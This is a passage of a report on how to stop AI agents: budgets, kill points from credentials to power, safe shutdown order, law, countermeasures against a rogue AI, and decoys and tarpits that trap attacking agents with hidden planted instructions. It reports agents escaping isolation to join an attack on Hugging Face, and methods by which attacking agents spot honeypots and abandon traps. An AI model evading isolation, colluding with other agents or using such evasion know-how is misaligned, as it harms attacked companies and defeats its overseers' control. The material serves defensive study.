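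An operator that limits each agent's budget also needs a limit on the whole group, because the separate budgets add up. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents in an internal test found a way to communicate, although they were supposed to be isolated. According to Perez, 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. If each of the 700 had been limited to $1, together they could still have spent $700, four times the median cost of GPT-6.2 Astra's attack.

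It often makes more sense to limit the harmful activity directly than to limit tokens. If a purchasing agent can spend at most $500 a day without approval, its unapproved purchases can't lose more than that each day, however little its tokens cost. In Bounded Autonomy, the budgeting system by Chen and colleagues, the host separately limits the number of tool calls, how long they run and how much they return, because running a tool may use no tokens.

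### Where someone can cut an agent off

Perez lists six places where someone can halt a running agent, from the model to the power supply, and finds that halting it at one may leave part of its activity running elsewhere. The table below adapts that list and adds the agent's credentials. The speeds are rough estimates.

| What someone cuts | Who can do it | How quickly it works | What it leaves running | Available today? |
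|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budget or time in the host | The agent's operator | Before the next call | Calls already sent, background programs | Yes |
| Credentials | The operator or the service that issued them | Under a second, or when they expire | The agent itself, and anything it can do without them | Yes |
| Access to the model | The model provider | Seconds to hours | The host, its background programs, any other model it can use | Yes, if the provider runs the model |
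| The agent's server | The operator or cloud company | Seconds to minutes | The model, copies of the agent, jobs on other servers | Yes |
| The chips' permission to run | The chip maker or a regulator | When the permission next expires | Everything on other chips | Only as a proposal |
| Electricity | The data centre or power company | At once, unless backup power takes over | Everything in other places | Yes |

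A host can stop an agent by refusing its calls after a deadline. A five-hour limit would have stopped every GPT-6.2 Astra run before it finished, but it would also have stopped every legitimate job that takes longer. *Optional Traps* (Ghifiardi, 2026), a study of AI attackers in a small test network, describes one run in which a three-minute limit stopped all five attacking agents and the purpose-built defence caught none. The agents shared one slow computer and had each taken only about five steps, so the limit might not have stopped faster agents in time.

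A host can enforce its limits only on calls that pass through it. Chen and colleagues assume that the platform keeps the keys to the models and tools, so the agent can't call them directly. If an agent can run code on a machine where those keys are stored in a readable file, it may be able to keep working after its budget has run out.

**Credentials.** An agent without valid credentials can keep running and making requests, but other services should refuse them. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a proposal for legal control of agents, says that revoking an agent's authority should also invalidate every credential derived from it, including those of its sub-agents. Each service will keep accepting a revoked credential until it receives notice of the revocation or the credential expires. The proposal cites Nvidia's OpenShell, a program for running agents in closed environments, which issues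 new credentials after a restart and invalidates the old ones.

Short-lived credentials expire even if no message gets through. If they last ten minutes and the host stops renewing them, the agent loses access within ten minutes, or after five on average. They don't help if the agent has already created its own account, so the operator has to look for new accounts as well as old keys.

On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered the model provider Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to an Axios report cited by Perez, the company had 90 minutes to comply. It couldn't separate its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Access returned in stages, and Fable 5 was available worldwide again on 1 July.

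This shows that a provider can withdraw a major model quickly, but doing so also affects every honest customer. Suspending a single account is much less disruptive, but the provider has to know which account the agent uses. Either way, the host keeps running, and tool calls it has already sent may still take effect. The agent may also carry on if it can switch to another company's model.

The operator of an agent in the cloud can shut down the machine its host runs on, and the cloud company can do it if the operator doesn't respond. Many cloud systems automatically replace a machine that fails, which would start the agent again, so the operator has to turn off automatic replacement first. In the Hugging Face attack, the agents had been exchanging messages through a shared store of software components, so cutting off that store would have been another way to disrupt them.

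Several researchers have proposed chips that stop working unless their permission to run is regularly renewed. Perez cites a 2024 report in which Aarne, Fist and Withers suggest a security module that would let a chip run only with a regularly renewed licence key. In a 2025 paper, Petrie and Aarne describe firmware, the software built into a device, that would need occasional authorisation from the manufacturer or a regulator. These designs are meant to control large amounts of computing power. They would be a clumsy way to stop one agent, because many customers may share the same chips. A licence renewed monthly could also take a month to expire, while renewing it every minute would require a constant connection to whoever grants permission.

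Cutting the power stops the machines at one site without relying on their software. Perez points out that it may also destroy the logs investigators need. Cutting the power also doesn't undo payments or messages the agent has already sent.

### How much harm happens before the stop

Unlike a budget, a triggered stop depends on someone, or a monitoring program, noticing a problem. If the agent does harm at a rate $r$, the harm done by the time it stops is

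$$H = r \times (t_{\text{detect}} + t_{\text{enforce}})$$

Here $t_{\text{detect}}$ is the time from the first harmful action to the decision to stop, and $t_{\text{enforce}}$ is the time from that decision until the stop takes effect. Actions already in progress and background programs add to the total.

Suppose an agent is wrongly changing two customer records per second. A monitor raises an alarm after 5 minutes, a person takes another 10 to investigate and decide, and revoking the agent's credentials takes 1 second. By then, the agent has changed 1,802 records, and another 20 changes already in a queue still go through. The agent also left a script running on another machine under a different account, and it changes one record every minute until someone finds it a day later. The script adds 1,440 changes, for a total of 3,262.

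Faster revocation would hardly help here. Ghifiardi measured a revocation that took effect within 303 milliseconds, but that speed would save only one or two records. Cutting the 15 minutes in half would save 900 records, and finding the script within an hour would save 1,380.

Detection can take much longer than 15 minutes. Hugging Face noticed and stopped the attack by OpenAI's agents without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. METR took three weeks to notice that someone was spending its stolen credits. The US research institute RAND ran an exercise about a global cyberattack by AI agents and told participants only after about a week of game time that uncontrolled agents were responsible. *Infinite Potential*, RAND's report on the exercise, lists identifying the attacker as a key need.

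People may also hesitate when they know that something is wrong. Perez cites a study of pilots who were required to abort a landing if their approach was unstable, but did so only about 3% of the time. An operator deciding whether to stop an agent in the middle of important work may hesitate too, especially if a false alarm would be expensive.

A monitor can sometimes give a warning before harm begins. In a study by Dhodapkar and Pishori, a simple monitor detected about 95% of violations by agents, on average 3.7 steps in advance. If the host can pause the agent at that point, it may prevent the harm entirely. The monitor's usefulness depends on how often it interrupts harmless work.

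A triggered stop would probably work better than a budget against the attack on the simulated network. Even the fastest run took more than five hours, so someone who checked the agent's activity every four hours would have had a chance to stop it before it finished. But an intruder can do damage before gaining full control, and the test had no active defenders, so it doesn't show whether anyone would have noticed the attack.

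Spending caps can also take effect late. If a cap relies on a bill that is updated every six hours, an agent that costs $10 an hour can exceed it by $60. Some of the thefts in Google's report on stolen access cost $100,000 a day, and at that rate the excess could reach $25,000. A host that reserves tokens before each call avoids this delay.

### Slowing an agent instead of stopping it

If an operator isn't sure whether an agent is doing harm, slowing it down gives people time to investigate. In the customer records example, limiting the agent to one change every five seconds would reduce the changes made during those 15 minutes from 1,800 to 180. If the changes turn out to be correct, the operator has lost some time but doesn't have to restart the job.

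Slowing an agent works when the delay in stopping it comes from people. It doesn't help if the alarm depends on the number of suspicious actions, because if the monitor triggers after 100 of them, a slower agent will just take longer to get there. Slowing the agent after the alarm would still help, because the agent would do less harm while someone decides what to do.

Slowing an agent in the middle of a change can also be dangerous. For example, an agent updating a firewall might delete an old rule before adding the new one. Slowing it tenfold between the two steps would leave the network exposed ten times as long, and stopping it there would leave the network exposed until someone repaired the firewall.

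The standard way for a database to handle interrupted work is to group several changes into a transaction, so that either all of them take effect or none do. If an agent stops halfway through a transaction, the database restores the earlier state. This usually doesn't work across separate companies' systems. If an agent stops after booking a flight but before booking the hotel, its user is left with only the flight, and cancelling it may cost money.

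Pausing between complete pieces of work is therefore safer. Bounded Autonomy does something similar, releasing its budget one subtask at a time. Chen and colleagues also warn that stopping immediately can throw away valid progress. But if the agent is doing harm, such as emptying a bank account, it should be stopped before it finishes the current subtask.

### Choosing a safe state

When something breaks or a signal disappears, a fail-safe system goes into a relatively harmless condition that engineers have to choose in advance. Perez describes an international machinery standard that distinguishes between cutting the power immediately and bringing the machine to a controlled stop first. An immediate power cut may be fine for a saw, but in a chemical plant it could cause a runaway reaction or release toxic gas, so the plant has to shut down in a fixed order.

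Many such plants have an automatic shutdown system with its own sensors and valves. In a common design, losing power or the control signal moves the process towards its safe state. This principle also works for agents. If an agent needs fresh credentials every ten minutes and the system that issues them fails, the agent loses access instead of continuing unsupervised. However, a fault in that system will also stop every agent that is behaving well.

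Leaving an agent with no access isn't always safe, though. Perez imagines an agent that controls a country's energy supply and diverts power from desalination plants to its own computation. Halting the agent wouldn't restart the plants, and the water supply might take days to recover. For such an agent, the operator needs a replacement that can take over at once, such as manual control or a simple program with fixed settings.

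The shutdown system also has to be out of the agent's reach. In 2017, investigators at a Saudi petrochemical plant found malicious software designed to reprogram the controllers that shut the plant down safely. They discovered it only because it had accidentally triggered a shutdown. An agent that can break into a hardened company network might also reach a stop control on that network.

For an ordinary office agent, a sensible order would be:

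1. Block new payments, messages and changes to data.
2. Complete or reverse transactions that are already in progress.
3. Cancel scheduled jobs and background programs.
4. Save the logs.
5. Shut down the machine.

If the harm is severe and fast, the operator may have to cut off all the agent's resources at once and repair the damage later. That decision is easier if the operator already knows what a sudden stop would break.

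### What the law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires that a person overseeing a high-risk system be able to interrupt it "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it to a halt in a safe state. High-risk uses include hiring and critical infrastructure, but a coding agent isn't automatically high-risk. The provider must build in the ability to stop the system, and Article 26 requires the organisation using it to suspend use if it has reason to think the system presents a risk.

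The Act doesn't define a safe state or say in what order to shut things down. According to Perez, it also gives no public authority the power to trigger the shutdown. The European Commission can order a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, such as the one behind an agent, and can fine a company that doesn't comply up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Such an order can remove a model from the market, but it would be a slow way to stop an agent that was deleting files.

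In the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments, made in Seoul in 2024, AI companies promised to delay or withhold the development or deployment of models in some circumstances. Perez finds nothing in them, or in the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, about halting a model that is already running.

US state law mostly requires developers to report incidents. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act (the current version takes effect in January 2027) cover certain incidents in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must inform an authority within 24 hours. Neither law gives anyone the power to interrupt the model. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to be able to shut down their models completely, but the governor vetoed it in 2024.

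Congress hasn't passed such a requirement either. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in July 2026, would require large developers to be able to stop a model from producing output, end access to it and shut it down. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order these measures after certain incidents. Developers would also have to preserve the model and its records, which would help investigators. The order that took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline relied on export controls, and no AI law gave the government that power.

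Vietnam goes further than the EU in one respect, because its authorities can require a system to be temporarily suspended after a serious incident. Korea lets government agencies request an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people. But only seven of the 40 laws, standards and company policies that Perez compared contained a binding duty or power to stop an AI system or service. None of the binding provisions covers the servers, chips or power supply that an agent runs on.

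More legal authority wouldn't always be enough to stop a harmful AI system. Perez had two language models classify 1,213 reported incidents of harm from AI and found that in about 80% of them, nobody had stopped the system. For most kinds of harm, people usually lacked the legal authority to stop the system, but for agents and physical systems, they usually lacked the technical ability. The database mainly collects cases in which something went wrong, so it may miss many successful stops. It also contains only two cases of a system resisting a stop, one of them a robotaxi that drove away from a police officer.

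### Copied weights and stolen computers

Most of these measures stop working if an agent runs on hardware that its owner doesn't control. This can happen if someone, or the agent itself, copies the model's weights (its parameters). The original provider can't suspend the copy, and the original host's budget doesn't limit it. The owner can still revoke the credentials it issued, but the agent may have others.

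A copy still needs chips and electricity. The 1.6 trillion parameters of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, for example, take up 1,600 GB at one byte each, which is more than eight H200 GPUs can hold in memory. A full copy therefore needs expensive equipment, whose owner can turn it off. Compressed versions need less, and small models can run on a gaming computer, so they are much harder to find.

If the agent is using stolen computing power, the victim or the cloud company can shut down the machines once they notice. The $600,000 in credits stolen from METR would have paid for more than 3,500 attacks at the median cost of $168, so it may be a long time before money limits such an agent.

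The number of copies matters too, because a single surviving copy could start spreading again. If there are 100 copies and investigators have a 95% chance of finding each one, independently of the others, the chance of finding them all is $0.95^{100}$, or about 0.6%.

Vermeer's (2025) RAND report, *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, is the most detailed assessment of such an emergency. Vermeer assumes that a catastrophic AI has already spread around the world, or is about to, and considers three things the United States might do quickly on its own.

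One option is to set off nuclear weapons in space, whose electromagnetic pulses could damage electronics on the ground. Covering the contiguous United States with a strong pulse would take about 50 to 100 detonations. Buildings might protect many computers, but the power grid could suffer enormous damage, and other countries might think they were under nuclear attack.

Another option is to shut down the internet. The United States might be able to disable the root servers of the system that translates website names into numerical addresses, because nine of the 12 organisations that run them are based there. But other computers keep copies of the information, so most lookups would continue to work for about a day, and an AI could use the numerical addresses directly. Physically disconnecting the network would be even harder, because there are more than 1,000 exchange points and 600 active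 or planned undersea cables. Even if a shutdown succeeded, it would contain the AI without removing it, and people would have to coordinate the rest of the response without the internet.

Vermeer also considers specialised AI programs that would hunt the rogue AI or compete with it for computing power. Vermeer finds these more promising, but nobody has built them for this purpose, and they might get out of control themselves. Vermeer concludes that existing tools are unlikely to be reliable and that governments and companies need to plan together before a crisis.

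Local measures, such as cutting the power to a data centre, could still stop an escaped agent in some cases. Vermeer deliberately leaves them out, but notes that they would probably be better than an electromagnetic pulse if the authorities knew where the AI was running.

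## Slowing an attacker's agent with decoys and traps

A company under attack can't use most of the controls in the previous section, because someone else controls the attacking agent's budget, keys and power supply. But the company does control how its own servers respond, and the agent has to read those responses to choose its next step. So a defender can try to exhaust a hostile agent the same way attackers exhaust legitimate ones, with responses that use many tokens and always prompt another call.

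Similar traps for human intruders are much older than language models. A honeypot is a decoy system with no legitimate users, so anyone who connects to it is probably an intruder. A tarpit is a decoy that keeps an unwanted visitor busy with endless, useless work.

### An endless tree of false folders

Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese (2024), in *Hacking Back the AI-Hacker*, adapted the tarpit to agents. Their program, Mantis, runs on the machine it protects. It doesn't need to know which model is attacking or which real weakness the attacker might find. It works in three steps:

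1. Mantis opens a decoy next to the real services, such as a file server that lets anyone log in anonymously.
2. When an agent breaks into the decoy, the reply contains an extra instruction that a person looking at the screen wouldn't see. It sends the agent to another file server, which supposedly holds the data it needs.
3. That server lists folders with promising names. Each time the agent opens one, Mantis invents a new set of subfolders and repeats the instruction to keep looking.

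Mantis acts only after a break-in because honest visitors are unlikely to exploit a weakness and because agents were easier to steer once they had made some progress.

Pasquini and his co-authors never saw an agent turn back once it was inside the tarpit. The agents kept going deeper, looking for a file that didn't exist. The server can raise the attacker's bill by listing thousands of folders at a time. If the agent keeps its history, the attacker pays for every listing again at each later step. The researchers also tried large files of random text, but an agent had to leave the file server to read one, and sometimes it then moved on to another task.

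Mantis was tested against three open-source agents running on GPT-4o, two of which also ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The targets were three training machines rated "very easy", and each combination of agent, model and machine was run 10 times. Easy targets made the test harder for Mantis, because an agent could often find the real weakness within a few steps. Without Mantis, the agents broke into the real machine in 134 of 150 runs. With the tarpit, they broke in in only 5 of 150 runs, and in 143 they stayed in the tarpit until the end. Mantis also has a counter-attack mode, which gives the defender control of the attacker's computer. Across both modes, attackers succeeded in less than 3% of runs.

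Each run ended after 30 rounds at most, so the runs don't show whether the agents would have kept searching for days. Pasquini and colleagues concede that a list of thousands of folders would make any human operator suspicious.

Some agents cost little to run even in the tarpit. In a separate test that stopped after 10 rounds in the tarpit, longer listings raised the cost of an attack by an amount that depended on how the agent managed its memory. The agent that pasted its recent results into every prompt cost much more to run than the one that summarised them. The cheapest agent cut off its prompt at a fixed length.

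For example, if each listing takes 10,000 tokens, an agent that keeps every listing in its prompt reads 550,000 tokens over ten calls, which costs $1.10 at $2 per million. An agent that cuts its prompt to 4,000 tokens reads at most 40,000, which costs 8 cents. Any attacker can add such a limit, and the token budgets that Chen and colleagues designed to protect honest agents would work just as well for a hostile one.

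Mantis also depends on the agent obeying an instruction that it finds on the target. *Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026), written by two of Mantis's inventors and others, points out that developers increasingly train models to resist such instructions, and it presents decoys that don't use them. For instance, an agent has to write a change record to get fake credentials, and the defender uses the record's wording to identify the attacking model. Combined with what the agents declared about themselves, this method identified the correct model out of 15 about 90% of the time. The decoys still make the agent do useless work, but the defender's aim is to learn about the attacker.

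### Decoys that grow as the agent explores

Newer agents largely ignore decoys set up in advance. *AgentSnare* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested four models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, on 15 web applications with known vulnerabilities, for a total of 60 pairs of model and application. Each model had three attempts per application, with up to 200 tool calls per attempt, and the table counts a pair if any attempt succeeded.

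| Defence | Successful pairs, out of 60 | Agent's calls spent on the decoy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29 | – |
| 13 fixed decoys, all at once | 29 | – |
| Cowrie, a ready-made fake server | 19 | 15.6% |
| HoneyLLMd, in which a model adapts the replies | 13 | 28.4% |
| AgentSnare | 0 | 49.9% |

The fixed decoys, which included misleading files and lures that waste computation, made no difference. The agents ignored six of them because they were unrelated to what the agents were trying at the time. They dropped another five after one or two checks. The remaining two failed because the agents already had a working attack on the real application.

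AgentSnare builds its fake server during the attack. When the agent opens a file that doesn't exist yet, a small language model invents one that fits what the agent has been looking for. An ordinary program checks the file for contradictions, stores it and handles all later requests for it, so if the agent finds a password in one file and tries it elsewhere, the result is consistent. Keeping this record helped in a separate test with a different attacking model, which could exploit 6 of the 15 applications when they had no defence. The attacker exploited four when a larger model invented each reply without a stored record, and one when that larger model was used with the record.

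If a decoy takes up half of an agent's calls, the agent needs roughly twice as many to do the same work on the real target. GPT-6.2 Astra's median attack on the UK institute's test network would then cost about $336 and take 31 hours, instead of $168 and 15 hours, though nobody has run this test. The extra money would hardly deter someone who wants to break into a company, but the extra time might help a defender who is watching. The defender would also get an alarm as soon as the agent touched the decoy.

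AgentSnare's false evidence may have mattered more than the calls agents lost to the decoy. Lost calls alone probably don't explain the result, since Claude Opus 4.6 went from succeeding on 13 applications to none while still making about half its calls outside the decoy. Of the agents' 724 claims to have completed the task, 648 rested on something they had found in the decoy. But the real weakness stayed open throughout, and an agent allowed more than 200 calls might still have found it.

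*AgentTrap* (Wang, Yu and Sun, 2026), another decoy that adapts to the agent, had a more modest effect. The researchers placed it beside a real weakness in a web application and tested eight agents, each with two models, running each combination three times with the decoy and three times without a defence. The agents broke in 46 times out of 48 (95.8%) without a defence and 38 times (79.2%) with AgentTrap. Five of the eight prevented break-ins came from two agents running on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a small, cheap model. In three other agents, Claude models recognised the trap and refused to hand over the key it asked for.

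The same experiment shows that wasting an attacker's resources doesn't necessarily stop the attack. A simple fixed decoy reliably made the agents use more tokens and time, but they still broke in 44 times. AgentTrap prevented more break-ins but didn't always increase the agents' resource use, because it is designed to redirect them rather than prolong their work.

Some defenders send the agent to a decoy instead of relying on it to choose one. In *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (Roh, Ryu and colleagues, 2026), a program watches for signs of an attack, such as a request for a fake page, and then sends everything from that visitor to an isolated copy of the application. Claude Opus 4.8 compromised 26 of 40 real applications without this defence and 5 with it. ARTEX, an attack program that criminals and spies have used in real intrusions, compromised 20 of 40 without the defence and none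 with it, although only 31 of the defended runs were valid.

ARTEX's attacks still worked in many of these runs, but they hit the copy. The system also delayed its deceptive answers by two to four seconds, which seems to matter little compared with the isolation. Roh and colleagues didn't test simply blocking the visitors they detected. Blocking might protect the application just as well, but a blocked attacker knows to try again from another address. With the copy, ARTEX reported a planted secret as genuine in 30 of 110 valid runs, so its operator would have received false information.

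### Agents that expect a trap

Most of these experiments used attackers that had not been taught to recognise decoys. In *Rouxii*, Cordeiro, Mongardini and Vasilomanolakis (2026) ran the same attacking agent with two prompts that differed only in whether they explained the known signs of common honeypots. Across 1,544 attack reports with three models, the agent correctly identified 19% of the honeypots without the explanation and 97% with it. It mistook the real service for a honeypot only 0.7% of the time.

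The telltale signs appeared about equally often in both groups, so the uninformed agents had the evidence but didn't interpret it as a sign of a trap. An attacker can fix that by informing the agent in a few paragraphs of text. An attacker who recognizes a honeypot can also harm the defender. Cordeiro and colleagues found flaws in the honeypots themselves and showed that an attacker could disable one while its monitoring still reported it as running.

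These were well-known open-source honeypots with published weaknesses. A decoy built for one application should be harder to recognise. When Wang, Zhao and colleagues ran Rouxii against AgentSnare, the decoy still took up 39.6% of Rouxii's calls, and Rouxii exploited none of the 15 applications. This is weak evidence of protection, because Rouxii had exploited only three without any defence.

An attacker doesn't need to be certain that a target is fake. Xie, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Penetration Testing in the Presence of Honeypots*, built an agent that weighs its suspicion against its budget. It gives each possible target a score

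$$s = bV - (1-b)P - \mu c$$

and attacks the one with the highest positive score. Here $b$ runs from 0 to 1 and measures how genuine the target looks, $V$ is the severity of its known weakness, and $P$ is a penalty for entering a honeypot. The last term multiplies $c$, the money already spent on this target, by a factor $\mu$ that rises when the agent is spending too fast.

In the experiments, $P$ was 0.438 and $\mu$ started at 10. A target with a severe weakness ($V = 0.9$) that looks slightly more real than fake ($b = 0.6$) starts with a score of 0.54 − 0.175 = 0.365. If $\mu$ stays the same, the score reaches zero once the agent has spent about 4 cents there. An agent with this rule can leave a tarpit without recognising it as one, because the target has become too expensive.

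The test network had 12 real machines and 8 honeypots. With a budget of $5, the agent confirmed 3.66 real machines on average, close to the maximum of four it could break into. When the researchers removed the last term from the score, the agent confirmed only 0.33, because it kept spending on the same targets.

The agent also checked each machine again after getting in. Abandoning honeypots at that point cut the average spending on each by 91.6%, from $0.50 to about $0.04. The check was unusually easy because the researchers had set up all the real machines to allow a certain outgoing connection and all the honeypots to block it. In a company whose real servers also block such connections, the agent might abandon real targets. The network was also small, and only 16 machines went through this check.

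### Closing the weakness or baiting it

A defender who knows about a weakness can fix it instead of setting decoys, so a fair test of decoys should include that option. In November 2026, Ghifiardi ran such a test on a mock service that stored records.

In a first trial, a page meant for developers exposed a real key to the records. The decoys included a backup file with a fake key and a kind of tarpit, an old interface that could return endless pages. The attacking agent touched neither. It read the real key and exported the records in six calls. There was only one run with each set of decoys, but the runs show that a tarpit can't slow down an agent that has no reason to enter it.

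Ghifiardi then moved the bait to the place where the agent would look anyway, and compared three versions of the service in 20 runs each:

| What the developers' page did | Agent exported the records | Service cut the agent off |
|---|---|---|
| Exposed the real key | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Nothing, because it no longer existed | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Showed a fake key that triggered an alarm | 0 of 20 | 19 of 20 |

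Removing the weakness prevented every export, so the fake key couldn't prevent any more. The service still identified the attacker through the key and then refused all the attacker's requests for 15 minutes. This block could help against an agent that goes on to look for another weakness, but the mock service didn't have one.

The model in this test had only 4 billion parameters, which makes it far smaller than the models attackers can rent. It could make at most eight calls and was told where to look. Even for this model, 20 failures in 20 runs are compatible with a true success rate of up to 16%. The experiment therefore doesn't show that fixing one weakness stops a capable attacker, but it does suggest that studies without a "just fix it" condition may attribute to decoys some protection that ordinary maintenance would also provide.

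The 303-millisecond revocation mentioned in the previous section comes from another of Ghifiardi's tests. The attacking program had a valid key, so only an alarm could stop it. It logged in to a decoy and then tried to export the records. The service revoked its access 13 milliseconds after the decoy recorded the login, and refused the export 303 milliseconds after the login began. An earlier version took 266 milliseconds for the whole sequence. Each version was timed only once, on a quiet test system. A legitimate program using the service at the same time completed all 100 of its requests.

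Agents driven by models took much longer to trigger the alarm. In a test with several attackers, three used the fake key 39, 54 and 59 seconds after receiving it. An agent can do a lot of damage in that time if it has another way in.

One legitimate agent also took the bait. Its instructions contained the correct key, but it fetched the developers' page, used the fake key instead and lost access. This undermines the usual assumption that only intruders touch decoys. Ghifiardi recommends treating the use of bait as strong but inconclusive evidence of an intrusion, and responding in ways that are easy to reverse. A tarpit would have been worse than a short suspension, because the agent's owner would have paid for the wasted tokens.

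### What the attacker loses and what the defender pays

A decoy also costs money to run. Cantelli-Forti, Marasco and colleagues (2026), in *Make the Adversary Spend More*, propose judging decoys by a Deception Exchange Rate:

$$\text{DER} = \frac{\sum_i w_i B_i}{C_D}$$

$B_i$ is the effort that attacker $i$ wastes. The defender calculates it by combining the attacker's time, commands, repeat visits and uploaded tools, each as a fraction of the highest value on record. $w_i$ is how much that attacker matters to the defender, and $C_D$ is the defender's total cost, including servers, model use, staff time and risk.

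Because of these fractions, the rate isn't an amount of money. In an illustrative example, the wasted effort is 0.29 and the defender's cost is 0.6, which gives a rate of about 0.5, but this doesn't mean the attacker lost 50 cents for every dollar the defender spent. The rate is useful only for comparing decoys scored in the same way.

So far, the researchers have measured only the defender's resource use. Their decoy is a fake server that answers common commands with an ordinary program and uses a language model for the rest. They cut token use per session from about 13,100 to 4,900 by sending fewer commands to the model and shortening its prompts. They haven't run controlled tests with attackers to measure the attackers' resource use. Other studies have measured the attacker's calls, time or spending, but without relating them to the defender's resource use in this way.

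Decoys can be expensive for the defender to run. Trapping one agent in AgentSnare took about 134,000 tokens. Wang, Zhao and colleagues avoid paying for tokens by running a small model on their own GPU. They estimate that large commercial models would cost $0.72 to $3.61 per session, and $81 to $485 an hour if 32 agents attacked at once. An attacker could therefore mount a denial-of-wallet attack on a decoy that uses commercial models by sending cheap agents into it.

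Whether the attacker gives up is a separate question. Cantelli-Forti and colleagues describe the attacker's calculation as

$$U = p \cdot q \cdot V - C$$

where $p$ is the chance of reaching the target as the attacker sees it, $q$ is how genuine and useful the attacker expects the prize to be (from 0 to 1), $V$ is its value to the attacker and $C$ is the cost of the operation. The attack is worth continuing as long as $U$ is positive. Decoys can lower $p$ and $q$ and raise $C$.

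Take a thief who scans thousands of companies for data worth $500, and a spy who wants one design worth $1 million. Suppose decoys halve the chance of success, make the prize look less trustworthy and raise the cost from $10 to $25:

| Attacker | $p$ | $q$ | $V$ | $C$ | $U$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thief, no decoys | 0.10 | 0.8 | $500 | $10 | $30 |
| Thief, decoys | 0.05 | 0.5 | $500 | $25 | −$12.50 |
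| Spy, no decoys | 0.10 | 0.8 | $1,000,000 | $10 | $79,990 |
| Spy, decoys | 0.05 | 0.5 | $1,000,000 | $25 | $24,975 |

The thief quits and tries another company. The spy expects to gain much less than before but would carry on until the operation cost $25,000, enough to pay for almost 150 attacks at GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost. Against such an attacker, decoys can delay the attack and give the defender information, but they can't make the attack unprofitable.

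The thief might not quit either if someone else pays for the tokens. With a stolen key, $C$ is close to zero and $U$ is about $12.50 even with the decoys. The tarpit then mostly hurts the key's owner, who pays for the extra tokens.

The formula also shows that wasting as much of the attacker's money as possible conflicts with making the attacker leave. A convincing decoy wastes more money because it keeps $q$ high, but the defender needs a low $q$ to make the attacker leave. The formula assumes that someone does the calculation. An agent with no spending rule may continue at a loss until its budget runs out, as the agents in the Mantis tarpit continued until their rounds ran out.

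### Wasting a visitor's resources or attacking its machine

A tarpit answers a visitor's requests with worthless content from the defender's own server, and the visitor can leave at any time, whereas a counter-attack uses the visitor's computer without permission. In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act prohibits intentionally accessing other people's computers without authorisation, with no exception for victims who retaliate. Many other countries have similar laws.

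The creators of Mantis used its counter-attack mode only in closed experiments and offered the tarpit as an alternative with fewer legal and ethical problems. Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues also warn in their 2026 paper that running code on an attacker's machine can count as hacking back, even if the attacker fetched the code from a honeypot. Cantelli-Forti and colleagues make non-retaliation a fixed rule of their design. Their system may observe, redirect and contain an intruder, but it may not enter the intruder's systems, and its fake credentials must not work anywhere else.

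The legality of some traps is less clear. AgentTrap got the attacking agent to hand over its own API key in 9 of 48 runs. Recording a key that a visitor sends may be defensible, but using it to log in to the attacker's account would be unauthorised access. Sending a reply designed to crash the visitor's computer is also legally risky, even from the defender's own server, because the American law also covers deliberate damage caused by transmitted code or data.

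Long, slow answers are easier to justify, but a tarpit that gives them can still be unlawful. If search engines, customers or their agents can easily run into it, it wastes the resources of people who have done nothing wrong. It is safer to trigger the tarpit only when a visitor does something an honest one wouldn't, such as breaking into a decoy, and to limit how long it can hold anyone.

The computer behind an attack may also belong to another victim, or to someone the defender can't identify. If Hugging Face had struck back at OpenAI's agents straight away, it would have hit computers whose owner it didn't know.

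## Whether overloading an agent can serve as an emergency brake

Someone who notices an agent doing harm may be able to change what it reads, even without control over its host, credentials or server. The traps in the previous section do this to waste an attacker's time. An emergency brake would have to halt the agent before it completes the harmful action.

Nobody seems to have published a test of overload as a brake. Researchers have overloaded many honest agents and have stopped some malicious ones with text, but apparently no experiment has used a sponge example or a flood of tokens to halt a misbehaving agent. The case for it has to rest on related experiments, and it needs five premises:

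1. The input reaches the agent.
2. It makes that particular model do much more work.
3. The extra work takes effect before the agent has done the harm.
4. The burden falls on that agent, and not on other users or on whoever is watching it.
5. Whatever the overload leaves behind is safe.

### Reaching the agent and making it work harder

An agent reads only some of the content around it, and its owner can filter what it reads. Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky (2025) planted text in network resources, including hidden comments in web pages, to stall, confuse or crash hostile agents. *WebMaze* (2026), a paper on a later defence, points out that an attacker who knows about this tactic can delete all the comments before the agent sees the page.

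People who can reliably get an agent to read their text often have a better way to stop it than overloading it. An operator who controls the host can insert a puzzle into the next prompt to overload the agent, but can also refuse to send the prompt. Overloading is therefore mainly of interest to outsiders, such as the owner of a website the agent is visiting, and they can't be sure the agent will read the page containing the puzzle.

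The input also has to work on a model that the outsider may not be able to identify. Sponge sentences evolved for one translation model had much less effect on others, and the same is true of newer attacks. When Han and colleagues put ThinkTrap's prompts on signs in road images, three vision-language models took about as long as usual (0.94 to 1.03 times their normal time), though this was a hard test because the prompts were written for text models. An outsider in an emergency may not have time to search for a new input, or be able to send the model the many queries that the search requires.

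A defender could prepare inputs for the most common models in advance, but agents may ignore them. In the AgentSnare tests, Wang and colleagues found that agents ignored most of the fixed decoys, which influenced fewer than one in five of the agents' steps on average across six models.

### A slower agent can still finish

If nothing else stops the agent, a delay only postpones the harm. Let $T$ be the time the agent would normally take to complete the harm and $D$ the delay from the overload. If people need $t_{\text{detect}}$ to notice and decide and $t_{\text{enforce}}$ to cut the agent off, the delay saves the situation only if

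$$T + D > t_{\text{detect}} + t_{\text{enforce}}$$

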